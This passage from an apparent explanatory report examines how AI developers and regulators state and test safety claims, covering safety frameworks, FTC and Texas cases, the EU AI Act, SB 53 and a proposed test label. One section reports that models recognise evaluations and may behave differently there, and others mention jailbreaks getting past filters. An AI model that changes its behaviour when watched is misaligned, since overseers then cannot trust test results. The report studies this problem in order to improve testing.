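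The main weakness is that developers don't submit system cards to NeurIPS, so the conference could reject a research paper but would have no power over a launch announcement. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that system cards cite NeurIPS research, and that other conferences have copied its earlier rules on reproducibility and ethics. Any effect on the claims customers read would be indirect.

### Scoring companies' safety frameworks

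System cards report test results. Many developers use a separate policy for managing the most serious risks, called a safety framework, to explain how they will decide which results would be bad enough to delay a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve of these policies.

The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave each company a score, quoted the relevant part of its policy and suggested improvements. They weighted the criteria to calculate each company's overall score. Anthropic got the highest, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

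Young industries may naturally score badly against aviation, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54 percent.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, such as safeguards | 21% | 54% |
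| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This affects ratings too, because a developer that fully describes its testers, their tools and their time, but doesn't define an unacceptable result, can decide after the test that whatever happened was acceptable.

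These scores are for companies' written commitments, not their models. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ from those commitments. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and some scores required subjective judgement.

Some of the policies have changed since. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has reached version 3.1. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives more recent grades, based on six areas including governance and technical research. Anthropic again came first overall, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. An investor or a regulator may find a grade for a whole company useful, but a customer can't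 tell from it how well a particular chatbot resists misuse.

### Why developers withhold details

Publishing the evidence behind a safety claim can be dangerous. A collection of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and so might a detailed test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues also recognise privacy, security and legal risks as reasons to keep evidence from the public. If test questions are published, a developer could train a model on them, and a high score would then mean little.

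Anthropic publishes risk reports with some passages removed. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the company's April 2026 policy commits it to minimizing these redactions and giving outside reviewers private versions of the reports. Readers therefore no longer have to rely on the company alone, though they still have to trust the reviewers.

The danger of publishing prompts doesn't justify withholding all eight parts of a claim. A developer can keep its 50 test requests secret and still publish the model version, the number of testers, their skills, the hours they spent and how many of the requests they succeeded on. Similarly, the European burglary standard makes the testers' tools and time public, but doesn't require a manufacturer to reveal where a particular door gave way.

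Some test conditions need to be disclosed more carefully. If all the successful attacks used the same language, naming it on the label could direct attackers to the weakness before the developer had fixed it. The developer could tell an outside reviewer the language first and add it to the label after the fix.

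## What the law makes AI companies state and prove

Singapore's info card and the STREAM reporting standard are voluntary, so companies can ignore them. Laws are harder to ignore, and they can deal with a missing test condition in two ways. Rules against misleading claims let an authority act after a seller has advertised a product, as the British advertising regulator did with walking boots. Disclosure duties make the seller state certain facts in advance, as the UK plans to require for construction products. Both kinds of rule can improve labels, but only some of these rules would make the missing condition visible to buyers.

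### A text detector with "98.3% accuracy"

Until June 2024, a company now called Workado advertised that its tool could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether a person or an AI had written a text. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), investigated where the figure came from.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built nor tested the AI model behind the tool. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, then put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took the 98.3 percent figure from the students' results for academic text. It advertised the figure to people checking marketing copy and claimed that it applied to text from programs such as Claude and Bard, whose output the students had not used in training.

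The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5 percent and it detected only 53.2 percent of AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent" and compared the tool to a coin toss. But 53 percent is the share of AI-written texts the model caught, while accuracy also counts the human texts it correctly cleared. If s is the share of texts written by AI, then

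accuracy = s × (share of AI texts caught) + (1 − s) × (share of human texts cleared)

If the 74.5 percent overall accuracy and the 53.2 percent accuracy on AI texts came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model must have correctly identified 95.8 percent of the human texts as human. It would then have been little better than a coin toss for a marketer who wanted to know whether anyone would notice AI-written copy, but much better than one for a student afraid of a false accusation. With the same two rates, overall accuracy would be 92 percent if AI had written one text in ten, and 57 percent if it had written nine in ten.

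A fair label would have read: "Academic text: 98.3% classified correctly. Other text: 74.5% at best, with 53.2% of AI-written texts caught."

### What the FTC required of Workado

The FTC's *Decision and Order* became final in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For 20 years, it may make claims about how well its products detect AI content only if the claims are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

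Workado must keep detailed records of any test it relies on. These include the test protocol, the data, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit how customers will use the product. It must also keep results that contradict its claims. A specialist could use these records to fill in most of the eight parts of a complete claim, but the order does not require Workado to show the records to customers.

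The FTC had apparently considered making some of this public. Its *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. The proposed order, *Decision and Order* (2025), contains no such duty, although it refers to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". The final version contains the same stray reference.

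Two advocacy groups, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the FTC to require independent testing, and the first also wanted Workado to disclose the tool's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint.

The order therefore does not require the label to say "academic text". It prevents Workado from advertising 98.3 percent for all kinds of text, but the company can comply by dropping the number, which it did. The email that the FTC made Workado send to its customers says that the FTC found no proof for the 98 percent claim, but does not mention academic text or the tool's poor results on other kinds of text, such as blog posts.

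### "Less than 1 per 100,000"

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Such software can "hallucinate", or produce false or misleading output. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, which is the same limit.

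A hospital could not tell from "per 100,000" whether Pieces was counting summaries, sentences or words. The company had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so a rate of one severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 severe errors. If the rate was per 100,000 sentences and each summary had 20 sentences, there could be about 1,080. The hospital would also need to know what counted as "severe" and how many items Pieces had checked. Even with a perfect checker, the company would have had to examine about 300,000 items and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 per 100,000.

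The Texas attorney general concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and settled with Pieces in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, its advertisements must clearly disclose what any metric means and how the company calculated it. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes a term that lets Pieces hire an independent auditor instead.

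Pieces must also give customers documents describing the software's intended purpose, its known or reasonably knowable limitations, and misuses that could make errors more likely. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Pieces must provide whatever else customers reasonably need to understand the outputs and watch for patterns of inaccuracy. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that breaking these commitments would be prima facie evidence that Pieces had violated Texas consumer law, which the company would have to rebut.

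This settlement helps buyers more than the Workado order does. To define its metric properly, Pieces would have to say what the metric counts and what "severe" means, and its explanation of the method should show how it looks for errors. The auditor option weakens the rule, because a hospital might get an auditor's approval instead of the test conditions. Architects relied on certificates for Grenfell's cladding in much the same way. The settlement also binds only Pieces, so a competitor could advertise the same kind of rate without explaining it.

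### Cases in 2026

DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases about misleading AI claims between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, finds that federal regulators and the industry's own oversight bodies have both intensified their scrutiny.

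The thirteenth case was about a marketing service called "Active Listening", which Cox Media Group and two other firms sold as AI-powered. In August, the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the firms to pay $930,000 in total. It alleged that they had lied about what they were selling, so a fuller description of a test would not have solved the problem.

Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" at the FTC, which has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about those abilities. A developer that publishes no figure therefore gives the FTC less to challenge than one that publishes a figure but omits a test condition.

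Two state lawsuits concern broader promises. In January Kentucky sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that the state calls the chatbot "dangerous" and wants a court to bar the company from designing or promoting it in misleading or unfair ways. In June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to EPIC (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

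Florida's case is harder to judge than Workado's because "safe" doesn't refer to a test rating. The FTC could compare 98.3 percent with the students' other results, but a court would have to decide what an ordinary user takes "safe" to promise, as the British regulator did with "waterproof" boots. If Florida wins, companies may become as wary of "safe" as the 1903 fire congress was of "fireproof", but they would not necessarily replace it with a rating.

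### What the EU requires for high-risk systems

Article 15(3) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

Article 13(3)(b) also requires the instructions to give the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that users can expect. Robustness is how well a system copes with errors, faults and unexpected situations, and cybersecurity includes its resistance to people who try to change its behaviour. The provider must also describe "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on those levels.

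That last duty would have required Workado to disclose the missing condition if the Act had applied to its detector. The drop in performance on non-academic text was a known circumstance because the students had already published the lower results.

Whether the Act would apply depends on how the provider intends the system to be used. The high-risk uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. In education, the Act lists systems that detect forbidden behaviour by students during tests. A detector sold to a university for use in exams could therefore be high-risk, while the same detector sold to marketers would not be. A public chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone could get dangerous instructions from it. Pieces' software might also not be high-risk unless it counted as a medical device.

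The duties also cover only the instructions, which go to the organisation using the system. The provider could still advertise the system as "95% accurate" and state the test conditions only in the instructions, where a student accused of cheating might never see them.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

No company has to meet these duties yet. The Act originally applied them to the first group of systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them and came into force on 27 July, only six days before that deadline, as Cooley explains. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates:

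| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for high-risk uses, such as education or employment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for harmonised standards in areas including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. Companies do not have to follow a harmonised standard, but a company that does can be presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

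The quality management standard, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers how a company organises and checks its work, so it does not settle how to measure a system's accuracy. Luxembourg's government lists the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as still in development on its Portail Qualité site. None of the major published documents on that list is a standard for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. The first part of the trustworthiness standard, on keeping logs, was out for consultation in May, as the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows.

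To produce standards faster, CEN and CENELEC have decided that they can skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation goes well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then deals with any comments in the next version, which it starts preparing as soon as the first is published. A company could therefore design its tests around a standard that the committee is already revising.

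Without standards, two providers could each declare "95% accuracy" after tests of very different difficulty. STREAM does not solve this problem either. The gap is bigger for cybersecurity, because Article 13 does not explicitly require the provider to state how skilled the attackers were, how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made. The provider might therefore write in the instruction manual only that the system "withstood common attacks".

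### Reports on the most powerful models

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude come under a separate part of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI. Developers can show that they meet its requirements by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

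California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its fullest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares what large developers must report.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Tests | Methods and results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results |
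| Limits | Limitations of the safeguards, and foreseeable conditions under which the case for releasing the model would no longer hold | Intended uses and general restrictions on use; no specific duty to give the limits of each test |
| Outside testers | Their available reports, or a justification if there were none | The extent to which they took part |
| What the public sees | A summary where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, with sensitive details removed | The developer's report, with some redactions allowed |

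The code comes close to requiring a threat condition. Its evaluation rules require developers to match their elicitation to what realistic misusers could manage, so a developer has to consider who those people are and what tools they have. Developers who follow the code would probably state the missing conditions in their report to the AI Office, but customers might not see them, because the public summary needs only "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards.

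Under SB 53, by contrast, anyone can read the report, but a developer can summarise its results without giving the testers' hours or number of attempts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the law would require OpenAI to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. It does not specifically require a result with the outer filters off, which exposed the weakness in SecureBio's tests.

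The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving dangers such as weapons or loss of control. So the required assessment does not cover smaller harms, such as bad medical advice to a single user.

Developers must publish a new report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. It is unclear whether a change such as Anthropic's decision to loosen Fable 5's biology blocks would require one, since a company can change the filters around a model without changing the model itself.

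SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, or about how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The rule could cover a false test result, but probably not a phrase like "our strongest safeguards yet", which can be true even if the safeguards are weak.

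SB 53 requires developers who redact a report to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers still wouldn't see a redacted test condition, but they would know to ask about it.

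## Why AI tests are less settled than a test with water

The hydrostatic test has flaws, especially at high pressures, but people can still use it to compare fabrics. Five features make this possible:

- Pressure has one unit, which means the same thing in every laboratory.
- The results have an order: a fabric that withstands two metres of water also withstands one.
- The fabric is indifferent to the test. It cannot detect that it is in a laboratory and behave differently there.
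- Another laboratory can repeat the test with practically the same load.
- The result is stable. It stays useful for as long as the manufacturer makes the fabric in the same way.

Tests of AI systems have these features only in part.

### No metre for harm or skill

Nobody has a unit for how harmful an answer is or how skilled an attacker is. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a model's capability as a "construct", a theoretical quantity that, unlike height, people can't measure directly. Testers have to infer it from how the model does on a set of tasks. A test has construct validity if its results are good evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

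Comparing several tests of the same thing is one way to check what they measure. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should generally do well on the other. If they don't, at least one benchmark may be measuring something else, such as how well a model follows formatting instructions.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how carefully researchers design such tests. Their team of 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. These were some of the main counts:

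| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A widely agreed definition, among those that gave one | 52.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

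Together, the first two figures mean that only about 41 percent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The definitions in benchmarks for safety-related qualities such as "harmlessness" were often contested.

The choice of questions can also change what a test measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain.

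The review covered published research, so it doesn't show how good developers' private tests are. Some of those tests use familiar units, such as working days. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams did scientific work with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

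A working day is a familiar unit, but the number of days here is graders' estimates. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic did not make clear how high the numbers would have to be for the model to cross the company's next danger threshold for biology. By contrast, a manufacturer of rainwear fabric knows before the test that class 4 requires 20,000 Pa.

### Eleven results or a thousand

Suppose a laboratory tests a fabric at ten rising pressures. A fabric that passes at one pressure has already passed at all the lower ones, so only 11 results are possible, and one number is enough to tell them apart.

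Suppose testers try ten kinds of attack on a chatbot. If resisting one attack does not guarantee that the chatbot resists any of the others, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible results. Readers cannot tell from a score of "8 out of 10" which two attacks succeeded, and they could be the two simplest. For example, a filter trained on elaborate jailbreaks might miss a plain request in a language that was rare in the training data.

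Anthropic reported in its system card for Opus 5.5 that the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 5, in longer conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When testers sent single requests, it gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. A buyer can't rank one model above the other without deciding which of these subjects matters most.

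Tasks that are harder for people aren't always harder for AI models. Leading models can complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours, yet they still miss some questions in Humanity's First Exam, a 2026 test that Kelly and colleagues built from questions people find easy.

The burglary standard deals with part of this problem by letting testers in the higher classes use the tools from the lower ones. A tester attacking an RC4 door has an axe but can still try a screwdriver. AI developers could have their expert testers try the simple published jailbreaks before inventing new ones. A claim that a chatbot resisted experts would then cover those jailbreaks too, though not simple attacks that nobody had thought of.

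### Models that recognise a test

Some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this recognition affecting a choice in 43 percent of the test transcripts it examined for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5.

cheema argues that the company gave little or no indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because testers could allow for an error that always went the same way. If models always behaved a little better in tests than in ordinary use, a developer could demand a better result than it needed. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that a model could also behave worse in a test, because its actions there have no real consequences.

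The problem also affects capability scores. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how a model can recognise a benchmark and find the answers online. Its score then partly measures how well it can search the web.

Models other than the most advanced commercial ones can also recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied this in 37 open models and argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A label should therefore state whether testers looked for signs that the model recognized the test, and what they found. Even a low figure would not rule the problem out. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

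### Getting the same result twice

ISO's instructions for the hydrostatic test specify details such as the water temperature and how fast the pressure rises, because laboratories know these affect the result. AI testers are still finding out which details affect their results.

One example is EvalDetectBench, which measures how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. Its samples of ordinary use are conversations that various AI models had with real users. Li and colleagues found that which model had produced a conversation accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in one set of scores, and could change the tested models' ranking. Earlier researchers had asked every model the same questions, but Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model because questions that worked very well with one were barely better than guessing with another.

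In a textile laboratory, a fair comparison means putting the same water on every fabric. With AI, the same questions may test one model much harder than another. Testers who adapt the questions to each model can draw out more of what it can do, but they have to show that they tried equally hard with all of them.

Test results can also depend on who grades the answers. Most of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed score at least some answers by checking for an exact match, which a computer can do identically every time. That works for a sum, but someone has to judge whether a set of instructions is complete enough to use in an attack, and careful experts often disagree. When two of the reviewers independently assessed the same benchmark, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving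 the same answer about 76 percent of the time. The reviewers were judging research papers rather than dangerous answers, but a chatbot's label could depend on similar judgements.

Results also vary by chance. In the invented chatbot test, attackers succeeded on 4 of 50 requests, or 8 percent. If the 50 were a random sample of similar requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent. An equally skilled team testing the same chatbot with 50 new requests could easily get one success or seven.

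A label can account for chance variation by giving the range next to the result. Anthropic did something similar when it noted that Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on election integrity, but within the margin of error. Without that note, a reader could mistake the difference for a real decline.

A range of this kind doesn't cover differences between testing organisations. To measure those, several organisations would have to test the same version of a chatbot from the same written instructions and compare results. The British committee that voted against the European burglary standards doubted that laboratories could repeat each other's results even when testing doors with a fixed list of tools.

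### A sound result about last year's models

A laboratory can wash and rub a fabric for a few days to imitate years of wear, but AI testers have no way to imitate next year's models or the jailbreaks that people will invent for them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly even a careful result can become too old to rely on. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience, and 84 percent of them scored 10 or lower on a 30-point survey of biology experience.

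The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial tested the models' abilities rather than their safeguards. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

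Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished that the results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Participants with AI tended to get further through the steps, and a later analysis of all the tasks estimated a modest benefit, again with wide uncertainty.

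Hong and colleagues put "mid-2025" in the title of their paper, which came out in February 2026. By September, Anthropic had judged that its newer model Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the models were different and Anthropic was making an overall judgement, not repeating the experiment. But the label "AI does not significantly help beginners in the laboratory" would have misled anyone who read it that September. A better label would be "Mid-2025 models without safety filters: 4 of 77 beginners finished in eight weeks, against 5 of 76 with only the internet".

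Safeguards can change even faster than models. Anthropic described the safety margin against jailbreaks in Opus 5.5 as "temporarily wider" while it worked on reducing false alarms. It therefore expected to loosen the safeguards it was reporting on, so test results from launch week might not apply to the product a few months later.

The safeguards can also affect results on unrelated tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The two models differ only in their safeguards, and Fable scored lower because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that did not involve cybersecurity.

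According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests worked on the less capable fallback model that takes over when the safeguards flag a request. A result for "Fable 5.1" is therefore partly a result for another model, and Anthropic could change that result by replacing the fallback without changing Fable.

### Fire grades and software proofs

Ratings can be useful before the science behind them is settled. The fire congress of 1903 adopted its grades before it had defined what counted as failure, and about two decades before Ingberg tried to relate furnace time to real fires. Architects could still use the grades to compare floors, and because the test conditions were public, later engineers knew what they were improving.

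The congress did have degrees, minutes and pounds, whose meaning nobody disputed. AI testers have some equally clear units, including hours of work, number of attempts and money spent. They can report these without waiting for an agreed measure of harm.

Some claims about work done by AI already have conditions as exact as a pressure rating. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

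The project started from fuzz tests, in which engineers feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Instead of sampling inputs, Claude wrote mathematical proofs covering every input within a limit, and a separate program checked each proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions:

- The claim covers 239 specified entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.
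- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux, the operating system, behaves as the researchers' model of it assumes.

Under these conditions, the program exits normally without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries, so a program could pass and still give a wrong answer.

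The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could try them all. The proofs were possible because "exits normally" has an exact mathematical meaning. The same method can't yet prove that a chatbot "does not give dangerous instructions", because that phrase has no such definition. The proofs show that a safety claim can cover an enormous range of conditions if its endpoint is precise enough.

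### A form for recording test conditions

When the endpoint is less precise, a developer can at least separate what happened in the test from what it wants to claim about real use. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes standard wording for this. The paper uses "sandbox" to mean a controlled environment in which testers can limit the harm an AI system could do, intervene if necessary and record what happens.

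In their form, the tester names the system, the sandbox, the ways of intervening, the method of measurement, the scenarios run, the property observed and the uncertainty. The tester makes any claim about real use in a separate sentence and limits it to what the stated assumptions can justify.

In the invented chatbot's test, twenty testers failed on 46 of 50 requests. To claim from this result that the chatbot is safe for schools, a developer would have to assume that pupils are no more skilled than the testers, that nobody gives them a working jailbreak and that the safeguards stay the same. If the developer writes these assumptions down, a teacher who knows that pupils share jailbreaks can see that the second is false.

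Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions. These include whether someone else could rerun the test, how realistic its timing is and whether results from a simulation carry over to the real world. Each dimension gets "strong", "moderate", "weak" or "absent". If D is the claim about real use and e(d) is the grade for dimension d, the claim can get no higher a grade than

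L(D) = min e(d)

taken over all the dimensions that the claim needs. A test that anyone can repeat exactly still gives only weak support if the evidence that it resembles real use is weak. If it is unclear how good the evidence is, the rule treats that evidence as absent, so a developer gains nothing by being vague.

Four worked examples show how much narrower a claim can become:

| What testers examined | Claim that goes too far | Main weakness in the evidence | Highest grade for that claim | Claim the test could support |
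|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software in a simulator | Safe on city streets | Timing, and whether results carry over to real roads | Weak | The software handled the simulated scenarios |
| A program that detects attacks on a test water plant | Protects another water plant | Other plants may differ and face other attacks | Weak | How the program performed on the attacks recorded at the test plant |
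| An AI agent using imitation websites and tools | Safe to use with real accounts | No evidence that harm to real accounts would be contained | Absent | The agent completed tasks with the tools it had |
| A robot controlled by an AI model, mostly in simulation | Safe to work beside people | Physical contact, timing and deliberate attacks | Weak | How the robot performed on ordinary tasks in the conditions tested |

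The framework relies heavily on judgement. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades themselves, using published sources rather than new experiments. Someone also has to decide which dimensions a claim needs, and a developer might be tempted to leave out those with weak grades. Singh and colleagues forbid this, but the rule depends on how well the reviewer enforces it. The grades are not probabilities, and a grade of "strong" on every dimension would not prove that a system is safe.

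### What standards bodies have settled

Singh and colleagues also compare their framework with existing standards. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, extends evaluation across a system's whole life. NIST's work on testing and evaluation stresses careful measurement and connects results to the setting in which people will use the system. This guidance is useful for choosing a test, but it doesn't specify how hard a laboratory should test a chatbot or when to stop.

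ISO's standards are more specific for some products that contain AI. ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of road vehicles, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from the limits of what a system was designed to do. For instance, a car that works as designed can still be dangerous if its cameras work poorly in glare. These standards help because a road vehicle has a fairly definite purpose, whereas people use the same chatbot for homework, medical questions and programming.

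In Europe, companies are still waiting for the AI Act's standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The quality management standard can't replace them because, as Singh and colleagues note, following a harmonised standard helps show compliance only with the requirements it covers. Good quality management doesn't show that a figure such as "95% accuracy" is correct.

The AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision. Singh and colleagues warn against treating participation as technical validation, because supervision shows that a company followed an approved process, but the strength of the evidence still depends on the tests it ran. A company could nevertheless be tempted to advertise its participation as a sign of safety.

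## The case for stating threat conditions, and the objections

Companies will keep advertising AI systems as safe while researchers work on better tests. One response is a rule about what sellers may say. A company could claim in public that a system is safe, or that it resists misuse, only if it stated six things next to the claim:

- the version tested, and whether customers get it
- the threat condition, or who the attackers were and what they could do
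- the endpoint, or what counted as a failure
- the result
- the date of the test
- the important uses and attacks that the test did not cover

For harms that need no attacker, such as bad medical advice, the company would describe the users and questions in the test instead.

The rule would cover advertisements, product pages and launch announcements, but not statements of aims. It would not set a pass mark or choose the test, so a company could publish a bad result or make no safety claim. The six items must appear next to the claim because customers may never see them elsewhere, as with the 20 mm limit on Mountain Warehouse's boots.

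### A sample label

This label is an illustration for an imaginary chatbot. The public would see one line:

> In a test of version 3.1 on 9 November 2026, amateurs with 40 hours each got usable hacking instructions on 4 of 50 requests. The test did not cover experts, children or other dangers.

A link would lead professionals to a table:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 3.1 in the public app, with the filters of 2 November 2026. The company has since blocked the four successful attacks, but nobody has retested the app. |
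| Threat condition | 20 adults with some programming experience and no inside knowledge, 40 hours each. They could use free software and published jailbreaks, and reword requests as often as they liked. |
| Requests | 50 secret requests about breaking into a company's network |
| Endpoint | Two security specialists agree that an answer is complete enough to act on |
| Result | 4 of 50 (plausible range for similar requests: 3 to 19 percent) |
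| Result with the outer filter off | 19 of 50 |
| Effort to repeat an attack | The quickest success took 11 hours to find. A beginner then repeated it in under a minute. |
| Earlier tests | July 2026, version 3.0, same threat condition: 9 of 50 |
| Tester | An outside company, paid by the developer |
| Not tested | Expert attackers, users under 18, conversations longer than an hour, the developer interface, requests about weapons or self-harm |
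| Next test due | 9 May 2027, or sooner if the company changes the model or filters |

A head teacher who reads "safe" might assume that someone had tried the chatbot with children. The public line corrects that assumption, and the table shows that nobody asked the chatbot about self-harm, a risk that may worry a school more than hacking does. A company's security manager would notice how much of the protection comes from the outer filter.

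The label is also much easier to disprove than "safe". If twenty similar testers got instructions on 25 of the 50 requests a week later, the company would have to explain the difference.

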